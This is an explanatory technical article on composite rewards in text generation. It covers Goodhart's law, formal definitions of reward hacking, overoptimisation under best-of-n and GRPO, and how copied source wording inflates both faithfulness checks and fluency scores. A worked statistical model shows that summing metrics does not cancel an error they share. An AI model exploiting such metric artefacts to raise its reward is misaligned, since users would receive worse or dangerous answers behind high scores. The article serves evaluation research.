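# Composite rewards in text generation: how several imperfect metrics collapse into one, and how to test whether they are independent

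## Metrics, rewards and Goodhart's law

A composite reward is a single number that combines several automatic scores of a text, usually by adding them. Developers use it to pick the best of several outputs from a language model, or to train the model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Each score in the sum, called a component reward, is easy to compute but somewhat inaccurate. Developers hope the sum will be more accurate than its components, but this depends on how the components err.

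### One task and two scores

Suppose a language model answers questions from a medicine leaflet that reads: "Adults should take one tablet twice a day. Children should not take this medicine." Someone asks whether a child can take the medicine. The designer wants an answer that reads well and that the leaflet supports. Nobody can score these intended properties directly at scale, because that would take a careful human reader for every output. The designer therefore uses proxies, which are measurable scores that stand in for the intended properties.

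For good writing, the proxy is a surface linguistic score, which depends on form alone. A common choice is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each word of the answer given the words before it, and the perplexity of an answer $y$ with $N$ words is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

Predictable text has low perplexity, so the designer rewards low values. Readability formulas are cruder and use quantities such as sentence length and word difficulty. Neither calculation takes the leaflet as an input, so neither can distinguish a true answer from a false one that is equally fluent.

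The proxy for support by the source is a surface faithfulness check. The simplest version measures the share of the answer's words that also occur in the source. On the leaflet, it gives the dangerous answer "Children should take one tablet twice a day" a score of 1, because all eight words occur there, while the correct answer "No, this drug is for adults only" scores 2 out of 7. The score doesn't account for negation or for who should take what.

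Stronger checks use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, or ask a large language model for a verdict. They would very likely catch the leaflet error, but they are far from perfect. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 7,793 summaries from SEAHORSE, a multilingual collection of human judgements. The models judged whether each summary was attributable to its article, and matched the human label 70 to 74% of the time. Their correlation with the labels peaked at 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated model trained on the same kind of data. Human raters agreed with one another on only 73% of cases, so noise in the labels probably explains part of the shortfall.

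### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in 1997, gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The older wording is more useful here because it specifies what breaks. A designer usually validates a faithfulness check on outputs from the starting policy (the model before optimisation) and finds that high scores correlate with real support. That correlation is the regularity. Optimisation then changes which outputs the model produces, and the correlation may not hold for the new ones.

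In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) used small simulated decision problems to measure how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They drew a true reward and a series of proxies at varying distances from it, then optimised each proxy harder and harder while tracking the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for text generators.

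One explanation of Goodhart's law is geometric. The behaviours available to an agent form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy's direction raises both rewards at first. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Optimising harder leads to more turns, and a larger angle between the proxy and the true reward makes each turn more likely to lower the true reward.

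### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing actions. For a language model it is the distribution over texts that the model produces for each prompt. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

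$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2). If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

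That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans each of the other rooms on 40% of days earns 1.8 in true reward and 0.8 on the proxy. A robot that only ever cleans the attic earns 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower. This case applies to language models because they sample their outputs at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all random policies in a finite decision problem, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some change always raises one and lowers the other.

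This is a very strict standard. An optimiser may never come near the policies that violate it, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it counts such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the starting policy, this is close to what a designer worries about in practice, which is that optimising the proxy will make the model worse than it was before.

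### Two ways of applying pressure

Best-of-n selection is the simpler method. The model draws $n$ outputs for a prompt, the reward scores them, and the system keeps the top one. The model itself doesn't change, but the distribution of outputs that users see does. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

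$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives about 0.64 for $n=4$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 for $n=60{,}000$. The pressure grows slowly because every candidate still comes from the starting policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable, and the next round of samples comes from the changed model. Its outputs can therefore move much further from the original model's than best-of-n outputs can. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare optimisation pressure across the two methods.

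A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ outputs, 64 in that work, and each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Its advantage, the weight with which training reinforces it, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers to the leaflet question receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. If the software divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$ when computing the standard deviation, the advantages shrink to ±1.16 and ±0.39. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate.

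Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in score. Rewards of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 produce the same four advantages, although the answers hardly differ in score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect for questions that a model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, where the small spread makes the advantages large. With an imperfect metric, a trivial difference in score can lead to as large an update as a substantial one if nothing else in the group varies.

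Training usually also includes a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the model and a reference model, normally the starting policy. The penalty is meant to keep outputs close to those on which people validated the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, it helped no more than stopping training early.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means raising a proxy past the point where the intended property begins to fall. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy does not exactly match the goal.

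Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of the effect in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters (a model trained to predict which of two outputs people prefer) stand in for the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two curves fitted the results:

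$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxy models and more comparison data gave better gold scores.

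If the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, each extra unit of proxy reward still brings, on average, $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ units of true reward. Such noise slows the average rise in true reward but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore suspect that the gold score falls, rather than levelling off, mostly because outputs drift outside the data the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better within that data but not beyond it. They did not test this explanation separately.

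Gao and colleagues used a reward model, rather than human judgement, as the gold standard. They caution that their synthetic results might not transfer to real settings because reward models tend to correlate with one another. They also optimised one proxy at a time, so their curves don't show what happens when several proxies are summed.

### Why designers add scores together

A composite reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ is usually a weighted sum,

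$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,R_i(x,y),$$

where the $R_i$ are the component rewards and the designer chooses the weights $w_i$. For the leaflet task there are two terms, the language score and the faithfulness check.

Researchers add scores together mainly because no single number captures the value of a generated text, a point Gehrmann makes in his history of the field. Early attempts to train text generators by reinforcement learning rewarded word overlap with a reference text. The models learned to produce the right words in disfluent prose, and researchers responded in part by writing additional reward functions by hand, each meant to penalize faults the previous one missed. The practice continues in *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), which trained translation models on the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. With plain GRPO, this sum replaces $r_i$ in the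 advantage.

Combining metrics relies on their having different flaws, an assumption that designers seldom state. The faithfulness check has to catch fluent falsehoods that the language score misses, and the language score has to penalise clumsy but accurate text that passes the faithfulness check. A text that exploits flaws in both metrics gets full marks, and optimisation pushes towards such texts. Ideally, the metrics would be conditionally independent, meaning that once the intended property is known, the score on one metric gives no further information about the score on the other.

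Automatic judges may not come near this ideal. In Gehrmann's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries. Two judges that are each right about 72% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on roughly 60% ($0.72^2+0.28^2$). Wrong human labels could explain some of the gap, since they make two correct judges look mistaken together. But Gehrmann takes the agreement as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text. Both judges score faithfulness, and a language score might overlap less with either of them.

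### Two senses of collapse

People say a composite reward has "collapsed" into one metric in two different situations. In both, the total score keeps rising while the quality of the texts stays flat or falls.

In shared-artefact collapse, a surface feature raises two or more of the component rewards without improving the intended properties, and the composite ends up mainly measuring that feature. For a language score and a faithfulness check, the obvious candidate is wording copied from the source. Every component improves during training, so plotting them separately doesn't reveal the collapse. Detecting it requires a held-out evaluator (a metric, judge model or human rating not used in training or selection) whose scores the feature doesn't also inflate. Changing the weights helps little when all the components reward the same feature.

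Takeover occurs when one component supplies nearly all of the training signal, because its scores vary more or because it is easier to satisfy, and training ignores or sacrifices the rest. This can happen even when the components are perfectly independent, with no shared flaw, and the neglected one is an excellent metric. Ichihara and colleagues found that plain GRPO raised readability but lowered translation accuracy. Plotting the neglected component's score separately reveals the damage, and rescaling the components can help. Takeover and a shared flaw can occur in the same run. A faithfulness check that has taken over will also push the model towards whatever artefacts the check rewards, and no other component will be strong enough to counteract it.

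## How a language score and a faithfulness check come to reward the same thing

The evidence that copied wording raises the score is much stronger for the faithfulness check than for the language score. Researchers have measured how closely the scores from several such checks track the amount of copying in fixed texts, with no training involved. The claim that copying also raises a language score rests partly on inference.

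### Measuring how much a text copies

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, defined two measures for comparing a summary with its article. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each word it finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the source, marks that run as a fragment, and moves on to the word after it. A word that occurs nowhere in the source belongs to no fragment. For a text $S$ of $|S|$ words with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of fragments $f$,

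$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}|f|,\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}|f|^2.$$

Coverage is the share of words that come from the source, the simple overlap score from the leaflet example. Density is the average length of the copied fragment each word belongs to, counting zero for words outside any fragment. A copied run of ten words adds 100 to the sum used for this average, while ten words copied separately add 10.

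In the dangerous leaflet answer, "Children should take one tablet twice a day", the first fragment is "Children should", because the leaflet continues with "not". The second is "take one tablet twice a day". The coverage is therefore $(2+6)/8=1$ and the density is $(4+36)/8=5$. The table sets this answer beside the leaflet's own two sentences, a scrambled copy of the second and the correct paraphrase, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

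| Answer | Coverage | Density | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults should take one tablet twice a day | 1 | 8 | True, but doesn't answer the question |
| Children should not take this medicine | 1 | 6 | Correct |
| Children should take one tablet twice a day | 1 | 5 | Dangerous |
| Medicine this take not should children | 1 | 1 | Nonsense |
| No, this drug is for adults only | 0.29 | 0.29 | Correct |

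Coverage doesn't distinguish between the first four answers. Density gives the scrambled answer a lower score, but still scores the dangerous answer far above the correct paraphrase. A faithfulness check that mostly follows density will also rank the dangerous answer above the correct paraphrase.

### How closely the older checks follow copying

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested two then prominent faithfulness checks. FactCC is a classifier trained on source sentences altered by rule, for example by swapping a name or negating a verb. DAE (dependency arc entailment), trained on human annotations, judges whether each grammatical link between words in the summary follows from the source. Durmus and colleagues ran both on news summaries from 16 systems. Experts had already rated these summaries for faithfulness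 on a five-point scale for *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020).

FactCC had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density. DAE's correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as strongly as DAE did, and significantly more strongly than FactCC did.

This comparison of correlations is slightly biased against the checks. Density is an exact count, but human ratings are noisy and most of these systems scored near the top of the scale, so even a very good check would correlate imperfectly with the ratings. Better evidence comes from cases where copying is no longer informative.

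Durmus and colleagues call density a spurious correlate, meaning an attribute $S$ that correlates with human judgement $H$ on the evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set. A metric $F$ is spuriously correlated with $S$ if $F$ agrees with $H$ on the evaluation data but not on the test set, where it still correlates with $S$. Their example is a hypothetical set of dialogue responses that are all either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would predict quality extremely well on this set, although it doesn't measure how well a response fits the conversation.

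They applied the idea by measuring how often each metric scores the more faithful of two summarisation systems higher, first over all pairs and then only among systems that were both abstractive (writing in their own words) and faithful. A system entered this group if its human score was above 4.5 out of 5 and its density was below 30. The density threshold is generous, since at 30 the average word sits in a copied run of 30 words.

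| Metric | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Accuracy, abstractive and faithful systems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 80.39 | 37.88 |
| FactCC | 78.87 | 38.26 |
| Density | 81.01 | 40.45 |
| Coverage | 56.54 | 26.60 |
| FactCC retrained on a newer model (Electra) | 77.85 | 27.70 |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.27 | 59.20 |

Within the group, FactCC and DAE did worse than random guessing, which would get about 50%. The group is small and its human scores lie within half a point of each other, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But rating noise alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Density also fell below 50%, which means that in most of these pairs people rated the system that copied more as less faithful. FactCC and DAE seem to have kept rewarding copying even in those pairs.

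The last row of the table shows how Durmus and colleagues tried to fix this problem. They trained a faithfulness classifier alongside an adversary, a second component trained to predict density from the classifier's internal representation. They reversed the adversary's gradients so that training pushed the representation towards one from which density is hard to predict. The resulting check correlated only 0.28 with density, and it ranked systems better both overall and within the difficult group. Its score in that group was 59.20%, compared with 27.70% for the version without the adversary. The adversary therefore seems to account for the improvement, although the higher score is still not very good.

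### Copying often is faithful

One objection is that a faithfulness check should reward copying to some extent. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) reports that summarisers which extract whole sentences are largely faithful, and that factual errors become more frequent as summaries become more abstractive. In the *SummEval* ratings, the four extractive systems all scored between 4.97 and 4.99 out of 5 for factual consistency.

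Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how faithfulness changes with copying. They used Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They sorted the training examples into four groups by the reference headline's coverage, the share of its words taken from the source, and trained a separate copy of the same model on each group. Three annotators judged each of 200 outputs per model. The model that copied least had a coverage of 50.25%, and annotators called its headlines faithful 71.83% of the time. The model that copied most had a coverage of 86.94%, and its headlines were called faithful 89.17% of the time. Scores from FactCC, DAE and an entailment model also rose with coverage. These checks therefore correlate with copying partly because the models that copy more are more faithful.

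This makes it hard to tell whether a higher score reflects anything beyond copying. Ladhak and colleagues propose measuring "effective faithfulness", which is the improvement over a control model that copies equally much. (A partial correlation makes a similar adjustment for individual scores.) Loss truncation, which discards training examples the model fits poorly, raised human-judged faithfulness on Gigaword from 83.33% to 87.17%, but it also raised coverage from 76.12% to 79.55%. Interpolating between the two nearest control models gives about 87.8% faithfulness at that coverage, so a model trained only to copy more would have done as well.

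Copying also isn't necessary for faithfulness. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to choose among the four models' outputs, taking the most faithful one and preferring less copying, they reached 98% faithfulness at a coverage of only 63.55%. The faithfulness figure is somewhat inflated, because they used the same judgements to select and score the outputs. Still, it suggests that for most articles at least one model had produced a faithful headline in fairly free wording. A check whose score depends mostly on copying would tend not to choose such headlines.

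Copying does not guarantee faithfulness either. Suppose an article reads "Mr Lee owns the plant. Mr Ortiz runs it. He plans to resign." A summary made of the first and third sentences is copied verbatim, but it implies that Mr Lee is resigning when it is Mr Ortiz. The top row of the leaflet table shows a different failure. "Adults should take one tablet twice a day" is faithful and fluent, so it deserves high marks from both components, but it is useless to someone asking about a child. If that sentence is among the candidates in best-of-n selection, a composite of the two scores may well choose it over the correct paraphrase. Even when copied text is faithful, rewarding it can therefore favour outputs that lack properties neither component measures, such as relevance to the question.

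### Newer checks and language model judges

FactCC and DAE are several years old, and later checks are better. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*. These included the specialised models UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, as well as GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, prompted to act as a judge.

They first trained a small classifier to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features such as word overlap. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and right, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six metrics did worse on the hard summaries, though the specialised models and the GPT-4o-mini judge held up better than the older metrics on cases of medium difficulty. Some of the drop may come from wrong human labels, since a mislabelled summary is likely to end up in the hard group.

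Their editing experiments are more direct. They compared how scores changed when a person minimally corrected a summary's factual errors with how they changed after edits that fixed nothing, such as appending random sentences from the source. For SummaC (a metric built on textual entailment), UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, the added sentences often raised the score at least as much as a real correction did. The original error was still there, so the copied text had in effect diluted its influence on the score.

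This is probably the most relevant result for a composite reward, because the appended sentences are well-formed prose, which a language score is unlikely to penalize. Ramprasad and Wallace found another weakness that a language score might partly catch. Appending a phrase such as "the document discusses", which isn't a complete sentence, raised the scores of the same four metrics by 0.1 to 0.15. Replacing the whole summary with a fixed phrase raised them by more than 0.2. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, appending the phrase raised MiniCheck's score for a false claim about the "structural memory" of water from 0.005 to 0.49.

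The GPT-4o-mini judge was much more robust to all of these manipulations, but it relied on what it had learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered Wikipedia articles that supported a false claim, and compared its scores for that claim and for the true one, which the altered article didn't support. It should have scored the false claim higher every time, but it scored the true one higher in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it made the equivalent error in 0.2% of cases. The gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed when the articles were altered.

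A language score might share this bias. Perplexity under a language model tends to be lower for familiar statements, so a perplexity score and a judge that relies on background knowledge could both favour a commonly believed answer over what an unusual source states. Ramprasad and Wallace did not test this, and 3% is a small rate. Still, their result suggests that switching from an older check to a language model judge may replace one shared artefact with a weaker one. It is less clear how much the newest judges respond to copied wording, because Gehrmann compared the verdicts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human labels but not with the amount of copying.

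### Metrics of content that respond to form

The two components can also overlap when a metric meant to judge content responds to the form of a text. Durmus and colleagues found this in dialogue by comparing learned metrics of response quality with two simple measures, perplexity under the language model GPT-2 and response length. Neither measure depends on the preceding conversation.

On the TopicalChat dataset, a simple combination of perplexity and length matched human ratings significantly better than any of the three learned metrics. MAUDE, a metric trained to distinguish real responses from corrupted ones, correlated 0.14 with human ratings and 0.24 with perplexity. USL-H, which combines three scores for different aspects of a response, correlated 0.32 with human ratings and 0.36 with length, so combining scores evidently did not remove the influence of length.

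They also looked at whether a response follows from a given Wikipedia passage, which is close to the leaflet task. Here USL-H correlated 0.30 with human judgements and 0.52 with density. An entailment-based metric designed for this purpose did only slightly better, correlating 0.37 with human judgements and 0.51 with density.

### Why copied text should also raise a language score

People usually write and edit the source, so each word inside a copied fragment follows the previous one as the author intended. Clumsy transitions can occur only where two fragments meet, or where a fragment meets a new word. Suppose a text of $N$ words consists entirely of copied fragments of equal length $L$. Its density is $L$, and it has $N/L-1$ joins. A 24-word text with a density of 1 has 23 joins, while one with a density of 8 has two. Higher density therefore leaves fewer places where the grammar can go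 wrong, and perplexity should approach that of the source. High coverage doesn't guarantee few joins, as the scrambled answer in the leaflet table shows.

This is an inference, but the *SummEval* ratings fit it. Across the summarisation systems, density had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.39 with expert ratings of fluency and 0.65 with expert ratings of factual consistency. Coverage had a correlation of only 0.16 with fluency. Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021) reprint these correlations in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* and put the threshold for statistical significance at 0.36, so the correlation between density and fluency is barely significant. The fluency ratings also came from humans, and an automatic score could behave differently.

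People who label summaries can also confuse fluency with faithfulness. Fabbri and colleagues describe a summary that was factually correct but repeated words and phrases. Their experts gave it a low fluency score, while crowd workers wrongly marked it as factually inconsistent. A faithfulness check trained on labels like the crowd workers' would partly measure fluency.

The effect may be weaker with today's models, because copying improves fluency only if the alternative is less fluent. In *SummEval*, the extractive systems scored between 4.81 and 4.94 for fluency, and the human-written reference summaries scored 4.79. The worst abstractive system scored 3.65, but T5 and BART, two of the better ones, scored 4.93 and 4.90. Current models write more fluently than most of those systems did, and a language model may well assign higher probability to machine-written prose than to a human-written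 source. If so, a perplexity score that doesn't take the source as input might reward copying only a little, or even penalise it.

The case is different when the score is computed with the source in the prompt. This is easy to do, because the generator needs the source in its prompt anyway. Egan and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the information content of a news passage about a whale. This quantity is the sum of $-\log p$ over the passage's words, so it equals $N\log\mathrm{PPL}$. It was 580 for the passage alone and 52 when the same passage came first in the prompt. Log perplexity thus fell by about 91%, only because the model had just processed the same words.

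Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, found that scores based on a language model's probabilities can favour copied text even when it is misleading. They tested 23 language models on pairs of summaries, one consistent with the article and one not. They scored each summary by its log-probability given the article minus its log-probability without the article, averaged over its length. Unlike ordinary perplexity, this score rewards the summary's connection to the article and subtracts its fluency. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM gave the consistent summary the higher score 72.4% of the time, but only 9.6% of the time when the inconsistent summary was copied verbatim from the article. Plain log-probability given the article worked better on these copied summaries, so Tam and colleagues suspect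 it is less biased towards copies.

The overlap will also depend on the source. Most of these measurements come from news articles, whose prose is clean and fairly easy to read. Copying from a contract full of long sentences would lower a readability score, and copying from a chat transcript could raise perplexity, so with those sources the language score may fall as the faithfulness score rises. Copying is most likely to raise both scores when the source has short, simple sentences, as the leaflet does.

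## Why adding metrics does not cancel an error they share

Averaging several noisy measurements usually gives a more accurate one because errors in different directions partly cancel, but an error that pushes every measurement in the same direction remains. If copied wording raises both the faithfulness score and the language score, their sum includes both increases. A small model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter.

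### A model with one shared artefact

Suppose $K$ metrics score each output, and metric $i$ gives the score

$$M_i=Q_i+bS+e_i.$$

Here $Q_i$ is the quality that metric $i$ is meant to measure, $S$ is a surface artefact such as the amount of copying, and $e_i$ is random noise. The coefficient $b$ sets how strongly the artefact raises the score, and we use $b=2$. All the $Q_i$, $S$ and $e_i$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The composite $C$ is the unweighted sum of the metrics.

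A value of $b=2$ is close to what Durmus and colleagues found for DAE, an older faithfulness check. A single metric in the model then has variance $1+4+1=6$, so its correlation is $2/\sqrt6=0.82$ with the artefact and $1/\sqrt6=0.41$ with quality. DAE's correlations were 0.76 with density and 0.38 with human ratings. The match is loose because DAE's figures are rank correlations and copying was not independent of faithfulness in that data. For a language score, $b$ is probably smaller.

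Now suppose best-of-16 selection keeps the output with the highest $C$. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the chosen output's composite lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. This number is the selection intensity. When a variable $V$ and the composite are jointly normal, the expected value of $V$ rises in a straight line with $C$:

$$E[V\mid C]-E[V]=\mathrm{Corr}(V,C)\,\sigma_V\,\frac{C-E[C]}{\sigma_C}.$$

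Selection therefore moves $V$ by 1.77 times its correlation with $C$, measured in standard deviations of $V$. Drawing more candidates raises only this multiplier, the selection intensity, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 2.07 for 32. The correlations determine how the selection pressure divides between quality and artefact.

### Metrics that measure different qualities

A language score and a faithfulness check have different targets, so each gets its own $Q_i$. With two metrics and a shared artefact,

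$$C=Q_1+Q_2+4S+e_1+e_2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(C)=1+1+16+1+1=20.$$

The covariance of $C$ with $S$ is 4, and its covariance with each quality is 1. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{Corr}(C,S)=\frac{4}{\sqrt{20}}=0.89,\qquad \mathrm{Corr}(C,Q_1)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{20}}=0.22.$$

Choosing the best of 16 outputs by the combined score raises the artefact by 1.58 standard deviations and each quality by 0.39. Choosing by the first metric alone would raise the artefact by 1.44 and that metric's quality by 0.72. Adding the second metric therefore nearly halves the gain in the first quality and slightly increases copying in the chosen output.

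This happens because the artefact has the same sign in both metrics. Its coefficient doubles from 2 to 4, so its variance quadruples from 4 to 16. The two qualities are independent, so their combined variance only doubles, and so does that of the noise. For $K$ metrics the artefact contributes $4K^2$ to the variance of $C$ and everything else contributes $2K$. The total quality $T=\sum_i Q_i$ has variance $K$ and covariance $K$ with the composite, so

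$$\mathrm{Corr}(C,T)=\frac{K}{\sqrt K\,\sqrt{2K+4K^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2+4K}}.$$

When the metrics share an artefact, the correlation falls from 0.41 with one metric to 0.32 with two and 0.21 with five. If each metric instead has its own independent artefact $S_i$, the variance of $C$ is $6K$ and the correlation is $K/(\sqrt K\sqrt{6K})=1/\sqrt6=0.41$ for any number of metrics.

The falling correlation makes additional metrics look worse than they are, because each one comes with another quality that counts towards the total. A designer who wants both fluency and support should compare one metric and two metrics against the same target, $Q_1+Q_2$. One metric has a correlation of $1/(\sqrt6\sqrt2)=0.29$ with this target. Adding the other raises the correlation to 0.32 if the two share an artefact and to 0.41 if they don't, so the shared artefact removes roughly three quarters of the improvement.

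Changing the weights doesn't recover the loss. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the artefact's coefficient is 2 whatever $w$ is, and equal weights already give the highest correlation with $Q_1+Q_2$. If the second metric were unaffected by the artefact, the correlation would rise to 0.50. If it had $b=-2$, the artefact would cancel exactly and the correlation would reach 0.71. A readability score can behave a little like this when the source is a convoluted contract, but a designer can't count on that for the next document.

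### Metrics that measure the same quality

A designer might instead add several faithfulness checks together, hoping that their errors will average out. Every metric now contains the same $Q$. With a shared artefact,

$$C=KQ+2KS+\sum_i e_i,\qquad \mathrm{Corr}(C,Q)=\frac{K}{\sqrt{K^2+4K^2+K}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{5+1/K}}.$$

If each metric has its own artefact, the variance of $C$ is $K^2+4K+K$ and the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+5/K}$. The table compares these results with those for different qualities.

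| Correlation of the composite with total quality | 1 metric | 2 metrics | 5 metrics | Limit for many metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different qualities, shared artefact | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Different qualities, separate artefacts | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Same quality, shared artefact | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Same quality, separate artefacts | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1 |

Averaging metrics that measure the same quality removes their noise but not the artefact they share. The average's correlation with $Q$ therefore cannot exceed $1/\sqrt5=0.45$, the correlation that a single noiseless metric $Q+2S$ would have.

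Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the general problem for panels of automatic judges. If $K$ judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

judges with uncorrelated errors. In the shared-artefact model, each error $2S+e_i$ has variance 5, of which 4 is shared, so $\rho=0.8$. Five metrics are worth 1.19 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.25. The underlying statistics is old. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low" when sources of information have dependent errors.

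A shared artefact can also make the metrics look more reliable. Afrin and Shihab show that, on a common scale, disagreement between judges of the same quality reflects only the errors they don't share. In the model, the average squared distance of two scores from their mean is 0.5 when they share an artefact and 2.5 when they have separate ones. The scores with the shared artefact agree much more closely, but their sum tracks quality less well (0.43 against 0.53).

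The scores alone provably can't reveal an error that all the metrics share. Each score is the output's true quality plus the metric's error, so adding any property of the output to the true quality and subtracting it from every metric's error leaves all the scores unchanged. A table of faithfulness scores therefore can't show whether copying is part of faithfulness or the metrics wrongly reward it. Only outside evidence, such as human ratings, or an added assumption can settle which is right.

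### When the artefact does harm

So far the artefact has only wasted selection pressure. Now let the true value of an output be

$$V=Q_1+Q_2-cS,$$

where $c$ is the cost of one standard deviation of the artefact. For two metrics with different qualities and a shared artefact, the covariance of $C$ with $V$ is $1+1-4c$. Best-of-16 therefore changes the true value by

$$1.77\times\frac{2-4c}{\sqrt{20}}.$$

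This is a gain of 0.79 when copying is harmless, no change at $c=0.5$, and a loss of 0.79 at $c=1$. Selection moves the artefact four times as far as it moves either quality, so the harm from copying can outweigh the benefit even when one standard deviation of copying does much less harm than one standard deviation of a quality does good.
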